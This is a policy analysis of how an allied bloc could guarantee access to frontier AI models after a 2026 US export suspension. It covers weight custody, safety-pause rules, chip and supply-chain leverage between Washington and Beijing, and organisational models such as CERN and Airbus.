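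Economists describe this kind of choice with a repeated game. Suppose that with each new generation of the model, the host decides whether to share it. Sharing pays the host *R* each time. Withholding pays *T* once, after which the partnership is over and the host gets *P* in every later period. The host values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. Sharing for good is then worth *R*/(1 − δ), and withholding is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). The host keeps sharing as long as

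δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The payoffs in this table are only illustrative.

| Situation | *T* | *R* | *P* | Lowest δ at which the host shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary period | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The model gives a decisive lead | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Decisive lead, host forfeits a deposit of 15 | 20 − 15 = 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Decisive lead, partners already hold working copies | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.71 |

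A government that sees a one-in-five chance each period that the partnership will end regardless of what it does can't value the next period at more than 0.8 times the current one. It might well share its models in an ordinary period, but it would withhold one that gave it a decisive lead. A deposit of 15 could persuade it to share. It could also be persuaded if its partners already held working copies, because withholding would then deny them only future models.

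The calculation assumes that payoffs stay the same in every period and that nobody knows when the last period will be. It also assumes that partners notice at once when the host withholds access, and that they never cooperate with it again. Real partners would probably resume cooperation after a short interruption, so the host would lose less by withholding access and the threshold would be higher.

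The weakest assumption is that the host does badly after the breakdown. A decisive lead might last, and then *P* could be higher than *R*. If *P* were 4 instead of 1, the host would not keep sharing without a deposit at any δ below 1. The deposit would also have to be larger for a more patient host, because that host cares more about the years of advantage ahead. It would have to be 18 if δ were 0.5 and 26 if δ were 0.9.

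Leicht proposes something close to a deposit. Members would commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, with no way to take it back if they defected, and a member that left early would lose its stake in the jointly owned laboratory. This would work well against a member that only provides money, but less well against the host, which could seize the laboratory and wouldn't much miss its shares. The host's deposit should therefore be held outside its territory, for example as cash in an account that the other members control or as chips in their data centres.

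A deposit deters only a government that considers the consequences for its partners, so members need assets already in their possession to protect them from a careless cut-off like the one in June 2026.

### What should members hand over in advance?

The guarantee first has to define what it covers. The two models that Anthropic suspended, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, differed only in their safeguards. A host that had promised "access to the model" could therefore give a cybersecurity agency the equivalent of Fable 5 instead of Mythos 5 and claim to have kept its promise. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but a less open supplier could send a partner's requests to a weaker model without saying so. The guarantee should therefore name the version and its permitted uses, and treat undisclosed substitution as a breach.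 It should also cover the software that runs the model, each member's computing time and, to address Chatham House's point about data, the privacy of members' requests.

Storing copies of the weights in several members' territory stops the host from switching everyone off at once. Members could keep these copies working or sealed. A working copy is ready to use on a running system, but anyone who breaks into that system can steal it. A sealed copy is encrypted, and the members split the key so that, for example, any three of five key-holders can open it together. If the host and one ally refused, the other three could still open it, and a thief who stole only two parts of the key could not decrypt the weights. But opening a sealed copy takes time, and the weights can be stolen once the model is running.

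Each custodian also needs chips. A 400-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 400 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. One server might be enough for a small team of security analysts, but a national health service could need thousands of chips. A member that owns a copy of the model but has no reserved chips could spend the first weeks of a cut-off looking for somewhere to run it. The guarantee should therefore reserve the necessary capacity in data centres that members control, and specify which services get it first.

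Successor models are the hardest to guarantee, because nobody can deliver them in advance. Without a right to them, the host could honour the agreement by supplying the same ageing model for years. The deadline for delivering a new model should run from the day the host's own staff start using it. If it ran from public release, the host could keep its best models for internal use. Partners would also need the training code, the saved state of unfinished training runs, and some engineers who had worked on them, so that another member could continue the work if the host stopped.

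### When may a member stop sharing?

A responsible guarantee would need a safety exception, because members would want to restrict a model within hours if it turned out to help ordinary criminals shut down power grids. But a host could use a broad exception to withhold almost anything. In June, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the supposed danger. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

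A narrow exception could let the host pause access on its own for up to 72 hours if it gives its partners the evidence in writing. A longer pause would need a supermajority vote, and access would resume automatically if the vote failed. Brookings proposes supermajorities for major allocations of shared resources so that no single member can dominate or block a decision, and the same rule would suit this one. The pause should also apply to the host's own users. A host that had to cut off its own hospitals' access would be less likely to exaggerate a danger, and it could not restore access at home first, as the United States did with Mythos 5.

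The members would still have to agree on what counts as dangerous. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed to score methods of bypassing a model's safeguards on four criteria:

1. How much the method lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily others could find it.

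According to Anthropic, the method behind the June order would have scored low on the first criterion because several weaker models found the same flaws. A developer has an interest in low scores, so a joint technical team should do the scoring.

Each member would also have to change its own law. In Britain, Canada and Australia, a treaty doesn't alter domestic law until parliament legislates. A minister there could sign the guarantee in good faith while an export-control office could still block a transfer. In 1946, the US Congress overrode the Quebec Agreement, which most members of Congress had never heard of. Each parliament should pass a public law that exempts transfers under the guarantee from licensing, subject only to the joint safety exception.

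The law should cover informal pressure too. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. A guarantee that prohibited only formal bans would not have covered that request.

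Remedies have to start before a judgment, because a tribunal can take years to decide who was at fault, and by then the disputed model would be obsolete. Iran's claim on Eurodif ended with Iran receiving money but no uranium. The trigger should be a fact that engineers can check, such as a loss of service for more than 72 hours without an approved safety pause. The key-holders would then open the sealed copies, and the host would lose its deposit and its vote until it restored access. A tribunal could later return the deposit if the host had a good excuse.

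### Outsiders and members who leave

A host will share weights more readily if its partners can't pass them on. Each member should promise not to transfer shared models to any outside government or company, and not to let a foreign buyer take over a firm that stores them. Brookings would let members keep their own projects with American or Chinese firms but forbid them from diverting shared assets or accepting deals that undermine the coalition's security. Leicht would let other interested countries buy guaranteed access one level below full membership, without full voting rights. These countries could receive the model as a service, which would limit the number of copies.

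Brookings also wants access to common models and subsidised compute to depend on continued contributions. This would discourage free riders, but it would also give the majority a legal reason to cut off a member that can't pay, perhaps during a financial crisis when its public services badly need the model. Under a safer rule, a member in arrears would get less computing time and have its right to successor models delayed, but it would keep every copy it already had and enough capacity to run essential services.

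Exit terms should distinguish a member that gives notice from one that breaks the agreement. Britain lost its place in Galileo's encrypted service without getting its money back, and Europe can't detach its laboratory from the Space Station. A member that left an AI bloc with notice could keep the models it had received, lose future ones and remain bound not to pass anything on. A departing host would have to give the others enough notice to move training elsewhere, and deliver its latest model and training state before it left. It shouldn't be able to recover its whole deposit just by giving notice, because it would then have little to lose by leaving just before a breakthrough.

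### The June suspension under four instruments

The table applies four instruments to the suspension that began on 12 June 2026, from the point of view of a European government that used both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Treaties and joint ownership each have two rows because the details change the result.

| Instrument | Evening of 12 June | How long access would have held |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract with Anthropic | Access stops | Not at all |
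| Treaty with the United States, ordinary accounts | Access stops | Not at all |
| Treaty with the United States, separate service for verified users | Access continues | Until Washington suspended the treaty |
| Local copy of the weights, with chips | Access continues | Throughout, and close to the frontier until about September |
| Joint ownership, everything in the United States | Access stops | Not at all |
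| Joint ownership, copies and chips in several member states | Access continues | Throughout, and near the frontier for as long as the bloc could train successors |

A commercial contract would have failed immediately, because Anthropic could not lawfully perform it. National Law Review called the order the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model, so few earlier contracts are likely to have covered such an order. A well-drafted contract could still have secured a refund and an automatic switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. That would have been enough for most offices. The settlement that ended the suspension also affects later models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for them. A commercial contract would give a foreign customer no part in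 that work.

Even a treaty that exempted the country's citizens from American export controls would probably have failed that evening. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too, and exempt Europeans would have lost it with them. At best they would have regained it when Americans did, after two weeks for approved users of Mythos 5 and nearly nineteen days for Fable 5. To do better, the treaty would have needed a separate service whose users Anthropic had already verified. Washington could still have suspended the treaty, though that is a more deliberate act than sending a letter to one company.

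A local copy would have kept running. Washington might have claimed that its controls still applied, since American export law can follow American technology abroad, but it could not have switched the copy off. The model would have stayed near the frontier until Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September. However, local users would have missed the safeguard that Anthropic trained during the suspension, which blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. A guarantee should therefore require developers to supply safety updates even during a dispute, and custodians to install them promptly. This is hypothetical for Mythos 5, because no American developer is likely to give a foreign government the weights of its best model. A bloc could count on such copies only for models it had developed itself or whose weights others had published.

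Owning part of Anthropic would not have helped, because a shareholder can't authorise a company to disobey its own government. Joint ownership would have worked only for a developer the bloc had set up in its own territory, with chips and copies of its models in more than one member state. The June order would not have covered that developer's models. If the member state hosting the developer had issued a similar order, the others could have kept using their copies and, if they had the training code and staff, developed the next model.

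### Theft and emergencies

Every extra working copy gives thieves another target. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and the thief can remove its safeguards. If each site has a 2 per cent chance per year of having its copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft across five sites is nearly 10 per cent per year. For a model as good at breaking into computers as Mythos 5, a theft could easily do more harm than a nineteen-day suspension.

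A bloc would need only two or three well-guarded custodians outside the host country, each with a working copy of the model. The remaining members could hold parts of the key to a sealed copy. Suppose that each custodian has a one-in-five chance of siding with the host or failing for some other reason. A cut-off would then leave the other members without the model 20 per cent of the time if there were one custodian, 4 per cent if there were two, and less than 1 per cent if there were three. A fourth or fifth copy would add about as much theft risk as the first but almost no protection. These figures assume that the sites fail independently. A software flaw shared by all of them would let one attacker into every site, so they should differ in software as well as location.

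Security officials might still refuse to let the most dangerous version leave the host country. The bloc could then send each model to custodians a few months late, once attackers had comparable tools anyway. That would protect hospitals and tax offices well but leave cybersecurity agencies exposed when they most needed the newest model.

The other serious objection is that governments break treaties in emergencies. A host that believed a war was close would keep its best model to itself whatever it had signed, and its courts would probably let it. Much of the guarantee therefore consists of things that members deliver in ordinary times, such as weights and chips, because a government that suddenly repudiates the treaty can't retrieve them from another country.

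Many cut-offs also happen in circumstances well short of an emergency. A single American bureau issued the June order without interagency review. A law requiring a cabinet decision and written reasons would not stop a determined government, but it would give the foreign ministry a chance to object before an official accidentally cut off an ally.

In an emergency, the host could still refuse to deliver the next model, and its partners would have to rely on the last one they had received.

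## Could the bloc withstand pressure from Washington or Beijing?

Even if members kept every promise to one another, they would still depend on outside governments for chips, models and raw materials. The American suspension of June 2026 hit allies by accident, but Leicht expects that a bloc that set out to build its own frontier model would face deliberate pressure, which could spread from AI to trade and security.

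### How quickly each kind of pressure works

Brookings thinks Washington could threaten licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter end-use terms in cloud contracts, and tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment. Washington could impose the tariffs under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president tax imports on national-security grounds. It could also use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining the bloc.

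| Pressure | When it starts to hurt | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting access to models and coding agents | The same day | The loss shrinks as users switch to fallbacks |
| Refusing new AI chips | When the next delivery fails to arrive | The loss grows each year as installed chips age |
| Tariffs | Within weeks | Exporters lose orders and lobby their own governments |
| Withholding intelligence | Within days | The loss lasts until sharing resumes |
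| Withholding weapons and spare parts | After months | Stocks run down |
| A side deal with one member | When the member accepts | The others lose its contribution |

A bloc could lose access to coding agents without any government order. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models, and he thinks its competitors might do the same.

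Washington can restrict chips almost as fast, although the effect takes longer. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau filed a rule requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 40 countries already needed such licences, by the count in The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Germany, Canada and Japan are not among them, but the rule includes a procedure for adding destinations. If Washington added a bloc's members, their existing data centres would keep running, and the shortage would first show in new ones opening half empty.

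Defence ties are harder to replace than chips. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to accept peace talks. A Japanese or Polish government that feared the same treatment might leave an AI project even if the project was going well.

Side deals use rewards instead of threats. Leicht's example is Britain, which Washington could tempt with large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. A bill before Congress, described in Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad*, would create a $500 million fund to help allied governments buy American technology. Shared among two dozen countries, that is about $20 million each, far too little to change a government's strategy. An export-control exemption would be worth much more and would cost the US Treasury nothing.

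### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel joined the United States in founding Pax Silica in December 2025. The State Department said then that the group would reduce "coercive dependencies", or reliance on suppliers that could use it to pressure other countries, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) The non-binding framework covers investment, supply chains and export controls, and members can invest jointly in AI projects.

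By September 2026, Pax Silica had 24 signatories. The EU joined in late June, after initial French opposition and while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The EU was also seeking a technology dialogue with Washington, but a Commission spokesperson said European legislation was "not up for negotiation", as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported.

In August, the United States seemed about to make membership in Pax Silica exclusive. Martina reported for Reuters, in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation in June. In the draft, the department calls signing Pax Silica "a commitment" that is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether or when the department would send the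 letter.

The draft's immediate target was a Chinese organisation that Kazakhstan had joined in addition to Pax Silica. But Brookings notes that the draft never names China, so its wording could also cover a bloc of allies. A US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", referring to China, so for now the draft is more likely to be aimed only at Chinese initiatives. Still, Washington would decide which initiatives conflicted with its own, and it could change its mind once a bloc began to succeed.

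Exclusion from Pax Silica might hurt a country less than the draft implies, because membership gives little protection. Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States on 15 November, and the chip rule came out the next day. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore and, except for approved buyers, to the Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also bars Israeli chip designers from one of the two statuses that let designers use foreign factories without a licence. Losing membership would hurt a country badly only if Washington made chip licences depend on it.

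The declaration also divides the bloc's candidates, since Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea signed it but the EU and Canada did not. The text is mild enough that a bloc could cite it in its own defence. As reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), it endorses "reducing excessive dependencies" and coordinated efforts against economic coercion, without specifying whose. Brookings recommends working inside Pax Silica on supply chains and protection from China, and alongside it on models, data and public purchasing.

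Some American commentators doubt that a forced choice would work. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica good and overdue, but asks why governments already worried about depending on the United States would bet on Trump policies that may not last.

### What Beijing offers and what it can withhold

China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, with 29 founding members and a headquarters in Shanghai. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, its stated aims are international cooperation, global governance and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI; they do not include a promise of chips, models or minerals.

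China's open-weight models are more useful to a bloc than WAICO membership, and countries can download them without joining anything. A bloc could therefore decline membership, avoid a quarrel with Washington over it, and still run Chinese models on its own computers. Those models may trail the American frontier by more than Epoch AI's four-month average. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) cites a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind.

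Foreign access to future Chinese models is less certain, because Beijing has been considering restrictions on some advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*.

China's stronger leverage is over materials, because it dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. Before the November summit between Trump and Xi, Washington was urging Beijing to export more of them to the United States and allies such as Japan, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. Japan was therefore relying partly on American bargaining for its supply, and it might lose that help if it joined a project that Washington opposed.

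Chinese restrictions can also work quickly. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, Beijing blocked exports from the company's plant in China. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Restrictions like these could stop the factories that a bloc expects its industrial AI to run, though they wouldn't switch off a hospital's AI model.

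### ASML's machines and Korean memory

The bloc's best reply to an American chip embargo would be to withhold things that American chip companies need. Only ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, its most advanced kind, and no other company could supply a replacement within a few years. ASML also sells most of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, although Nikon and Canon in Japan make them too.

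But ASML can't build its EUV machines without American parts. The mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, but the light source comes from a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. If Washington blocked exports of the light source, ASML could not finish any new EUV machines.

Withholding the machines is also a weaker threat against Washington because most of them go to companies outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. To reduce Nvidia's supply, the bloc would have to withhold machines from TSMC, which had no part in the dispute and makes the chips that the bloc wants to buy.

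High-bandwidth memory would give the bloc faster leverage. Nvidia needs several stacks of it for every AI processor, so if supplies were cut off, its shipments would fall as soon as stocks ran out, perhaps within weeks or months. South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung make most of it, but the third large supplier, Micron, is American and could replace part of the loss. Leicht includes memory in his plan only "if East Asia joins", and he doubts that South Korea would. The founders he considers likely would therefore have only the slower form of leverage.

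### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export law covers foreign-made goods in two main ways. It covers a foreign machine if American parts make up more than a set share of the machine's value, usually 25 per cent but lower for some destinations and zero for some chipmaking machines. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also cover goods with no American parts if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment came from such technology.

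If a German company designs an AI processor and has it made in Taiwan, the rule can require American permission to export it to Germany, because the factory uses American tools to deposit, etch and inspect the chip's layers. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of the version that covers advanced chips.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment. It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The MATCH Act, a tougher bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give both countries a deadline to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they missed it, the Commerce Department could extend its jurisdiction to any foreign machine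 containing American technology.

The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk and that the Dutch government wants the bill withdrawn. In October, IO+ gave the allies' deadline as 150 days. By early December, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), the deadline was eight months and Congress was deciding whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

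In 2026, Beijing adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. Any decision ASML made about a Chinese customer's machine could then break either Chinese law or the sanctioning country's law.

These American rules can forbid a sale but can't compel one. If the Netherlands refused export licences for machines going to Taiwan or Arizona, Washington could not use the foreign direct product rule to obtain the machines. It would have to retaliate by withholding parts, chips or something unrelated.

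### The bloc's weapon takes longer to work

Chipmakers order EUV machines a year or more before they need them, then spend months installing and adjusting them. A factory that stopped receiving new machines would keep producing with its existing ones. The bloc could reduce the factory's output sooner by withdrawing the engineers and spare parts that keep those machines running, but even that would probably take weeks or months.

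China's experience shows how slowly such a ban works. The Dutch have kept EUV machines from Chinese buyers since 2019. Seven years later, SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, still makes AI processors for Huawei with DUV machines. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same output. One analyst thinks Chinese firms can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. But the bans also helped local toolmakers, whose share of Chinese sales rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026.

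Suppose the bloc loses *c* a month from the first day of a dispute. The United States loses *h* a month, but only after a delay of *L* months. American losses catch up with the bloc's after

*T* = *hL* / (*h* − *c*)

months, provided *h* is greater than *c*. If *h* is three times *c* and the delay is a year (invented figures), that takes 18 months, and by then each side has lost 18*c*. Fallbacks that halved the bloc's monthly loss would bring the date forward only to 14.4 months, but they would cut its total loss by then to 7.2*c*. The bloc would gain more from being able to hold out than from having a slightly stronger threat.

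The formula leaves out investors' expectations. If investors believed the threat, they would sell Nvidia's shares immediately rather than wait a year, so Washington would face some of the political damage at once. But they would have to believe that the bloc would damage its own chip supply and wait many months for the result.

### Should the bloc threaten at all?

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped selling chips to the project, the members would restrict exports of EUV machines, raw materials and, if they could, memory. He thinks this could work better than the usual talk of using ASML as leverage because the whole coalition would back it, and because Washington would only have to keep selling chips to a project that it probably expected to fail. He also calls the plan "a highly risky bet", since it would use up leverage that the members could otherwise trade for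 access to American models.

Brookings agrees that American industry depends on European, Japanese and Korean inputs, but argues that members should not use them to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It says mutual dependence should be a reason for restraint on both sides, and that members should make it more visible and better organised without threatening anyone.

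The disagreement is about how Washington would react to an explicit threat. Brookings is probably right about the early years. If the bloc announced a shield before it had any fallbacks, Washington would have a reason to act first, and American measures work faster than the bloc's. The announcement would also invite pressure on the Netherlands, which alone grants ASML's export licences. Washington could offer to exempt ASML from the MATCH Act if The Hague refused to take part in the shield.

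The argument for restraint is weaker once an embargo has begun, because the members would need a response. Drafting one from scratch in 27 parliaments would take too long. They could prepare the legal powers in advance, allow their use only in response to a deliberate cut-off of chips, and say little about them. This would keep most of the deterrent in Leicht's plan while giving Washington less to object to.

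### Would Nvidia protect its customers?

Leicht's plan to shield the bloc is aimed at Nvidia as much as at the US government. He considers Nvidia's wish for many different buyers the project's strongest asset, because the company has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped reverse a ban on chip sales to China in 2025, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

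The bloc could be as valuable to Nvidia as China is. Leicht's project would spend $275–300 billion on installed chips over four years. Assuming half of that went to Nvidia, the company would receive about $9 billion a quarter. Observer reports that customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about 8 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

But Nvidia would lose much less than $9 billion a quarter if other buyers were waiting for the same chips. Leicht acknowledges that Nvidia may not have enough chips for all its best customers. During such a shortage, Nvidia would still want the bloc's orders but would have little reason to fight hard for them.

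Nvidia's influence also depends heavily on CEO Jensen Huang's relationship with President Trump. Huang resigned in November after reports of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom some American officials suspected of working for Beijing, which China denied. PBS News' *Trump backs campaign to reinstate Huang as CEO of Nvidia* (2026) reported that Trump backed a campaign to reinstate him, and he returned after 11 days. During his absence, the Commerce Department issued its long-awaited chip rule, and lawmakers from both parties were coming out in support of tougher controls. According to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* (2026), a former official had told the *Washington Post* that some of Trump's security team wanted to destroy Huang's influence.

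Nvidia's lobbying might delay an embargo or win exemptions from it. But the lobbying would be most likely to fail when the bloc's project was close to the frontier, because intelligence agencies would be most worried about it then.

### Which defences would help?

| Defence | Keep running | Keep improving | Refuse the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled chips | Yes, for years | For about one chip generation | Helps the bloc hold out |
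| Portable workloads | Yes, if a usable alternative exists | No | Helps against one supplier |
| Open-weight fallbacks | Yes | By adaptation, then only while others publish | Helps in short disputes |
| Alternative chips | Eventually | Partly | Helps once factories are independent |
| Joint response | No | No | Yes, against threats but not against offers |

The members should install most of the chip reserve that Brookings recommends and let universities and companies use the spare capacity. If there is a cut-off, hospitals and the project's own researchers would have first claim on it.

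American rules would still apply to those chips. Under the November rule, a data centre anywhere needs authorisation before it starts renting out large amounts of computing to companies based in China, even on chips it already has, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Linked data centres that work as a single system count as one site, so the data centres of a bloc that trained one model across several countries could be counted together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule doesn't ban American chips in allied data centres. Still, it shows that Washington can attach conditions to chips after they are sold. Issuing a rule could not disable the chips, but an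 operator that disobeyed might never receive more.

Portable workloads are programs that an organisation can move between models and clouds without rewriting them. They are cheap protection if the alternative model or cloud is under a different government's jurisdiction. A ministry should rehearse moving its programs to an open-weight model on domestic computers to find out which ones fail.

Alternative chips would help least in the short term. A bloc could design its own processors, but most advanced factories, including Samsung's, rely on American tools. Holland & Knight reports that factories now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Designers in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada can qualify, but only while Washington keeps the current rule. Buying Chinese processors would put the bloc's supply under Beijing's control,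 and China probably has few to spare because SMIC's yields are low.

A rule that all members respond to pressure on any one of them would do the most to help the bloc refuse outside demands. The EU already has such a law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It allows tariffs, export restrictions and other countermeasures when a foreign government tries to force a policy change on the Union or a member state. The investigation can take four months and the member states' vote another two, whereas a supplier could switch off a model within a day.

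Retaliation is also expensive for the members that carry it out, so each would prefer the others to do it. Compensation would be easier to promise. If Washington put a tariff on Canadian aluminium because of the AI project, the other members could cover part of the loss from a common fund while they negotiated. This would not escalate the dispute, and payments could start within weeks.

The same fund could help prevent side deals. A promise to retaliate against coercion doesn't address them, because a member that accepts a generous offer hasn't been coerced. The Netherlands would be the most important case. Replacing the profit on $9 billion of lost Chinese sales would cost a few billion dollars, which a bloc planning to spend $125 billion a year could afford. Britain, Japan and South Korea would be harder to compensate, because no fund could replace American military protection.

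With spare chips, rehearsed fallback plans and such a fund, the bloc could probably refuse American demands throughout a months-long dispute. In a multi-year embargo, it would keep its hospitals running, but its frontier project would stop advancing once the spare chips were used up.

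## How should the bloc be organised, and does any existing group come close?

A compensation fund, a chip reserve and a shared developer all need someone to run them. The members could set up a treaty laboratory like CERN, the European particle-physics centre near Geneva, or a company with state shareholders, like Airbus. They could use a Joint Undertaking, a public body that the EU creates to run a research programme with partners. Or they could fund something that works like a private laboratory and appoint ministers to deal with it.

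### A treaty laboratory or an EU body

CERN's convention took effect in September 1954, nearly five years after the physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory. Its first large accelerator started up in 1959. Member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the council. This arrangement has lasted partly because particle physics rarely gives a member a military or commercial advantage worth fighting over.

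The convention also rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. An AI laboratory under the same terms would have to publish every model, including one that could help criminals break into power grids. A bloc could copy CERN's voting and funding rules, but it would need a different policy on secrecy.

*Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends a Joint Undertaking, a legal form the EU's treaties already allow. It rejects CERN's legal form as too slow to set up. A Joint Undertaking can take money from the EU, governments and companies, set its own pay, sell licences and share profits among its members.

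The laboratory would control its own models. It would publish the early ones, license the weights of riskier ones to vetted companies, and run the most dangerous ones itself. A board of political representatives from the member countries would decide strategy, and a director would run the laboratory from day to day. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no vote.

The Centre for Future Generations estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. At the prices Leicht assumes, that would buy roughly 300,000 chips, a tenth of what he thinks a frontier project needs. The figure is lower partly because the blueprint doesn't require the laboratory to reach the frontier at first.

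The blueprint's main argument for this legal form is speed. It cites EuroHPC JU, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC JU became independent of the Commission only in 2020, almost two years after it began operating, and its first supercomputers opened in 2021. It also struggled to hire. EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023, and the Centre for Future Generations warns a new laboratory against copying the restrictive hiring rules that EuroHPC JU chose.

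A Joint Undertaking would suit a bloc wider than the EU less well. The Council of the EU, made up of the member states' governments, adopts the regulation that creates such a body and can amend it. Canada or Britain could be a full member of the laboratory and still have no vote if the Council changed the laboratory's rules. A British government would probably be wary of this, because Britain lost access to the secure parts of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, after Brexit.

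### What Airbus had and Gaia-X lacked

Airbus began as a partnership of national manufacturers rather than a company with its own capital. In 1967 France, Britain and West Germany agreed to develop a large short-haul airliner, provided that their national airlines ordered 75. The orders didn't come, and Britain withdrew in 1969. France and West Germany continued with equal shares, and in December 1970 their manufacturers formed Airbus Industrie as an economic interest grouping, a type of French partnership. It sold the aircraft, while its partners owned the factories, made the parts and bore the losses. The governments lent most of the development money, which was to be repaid through a levy on each aircraft sold.

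Launch orders mattered less to Airbus than continued government funding. Air France signed the first contract, for six aircraft, in November 1971, more than two years after the two governments had committed themselves. The A300 entered service in 1974, and Airbus then went well over a year without a new customer, surviving because the governments kept paying. In 1978 the US airline Eastern Air Lines ordered 23 A300s after trying four almost free of charge.

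Until Airbus became a single integrated company in 2001, each partner was both an owner and a supplier, so it had reason to charge a high price for its own parts and keep its real costs secret. An AI bloc could easily create the same problem if the shareholders of its laboratory also sold it chips or cloud services.

Gaia-X began in 2019 as a German proposal to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies, and France soon joined. Its 22 founding companies and institutes set up a non-profit association in Brussels. The association writes rules for data sharing and cloud services, and certifies services that follow them. It doesn't own data centres or sell computing. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei became members, though they could not sit on the board. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in 2021, complaining that the project was reinforcing the status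 quo.

European carmakers and their suppliers used Gaia-X's principles in Catena-X, a network for sharing data about parts. But a ministry that wanted to leave its American cloud could not buy a replacement from Gaia-X, because nobody there was responsible for building one. Airbus, by contrast, had customers and lenders, and it was clear whether its aircraft worked.

These advantages don't guarantee success. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France agreed to build in 1962, had a treaty, funding from both governments and options from airlines for more than 70 aircraft. The airlines let the options lapse, and only Air France and British Airways bought it. In 1964 a new British government wanted to cancel the project but stayed in, largely because the treaty had no exit clause and France could have sued. A binding commitment makes it harder for nervous ministers to abandon a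 project, whether the project is good or bad.

### A company with a minister in each capital

Leicht wants the laboratory to copy the structure of the leading American developers because no other structure has produced a frontier model. The members' governments would own and fund most of it. A small group of founders, chosen for their research judgment, would control the technical work. The project would absorb useful teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but not the companies' management structures.

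Leicht proposes that each government appoint a "project czar", a politician of roughly ministerial rank with a team of AI specialists. The czars would explain the project to their governments and warn the project when it approached a political limit. They would be kept entirely separate from the technical work so that officials couldn't slow it down.

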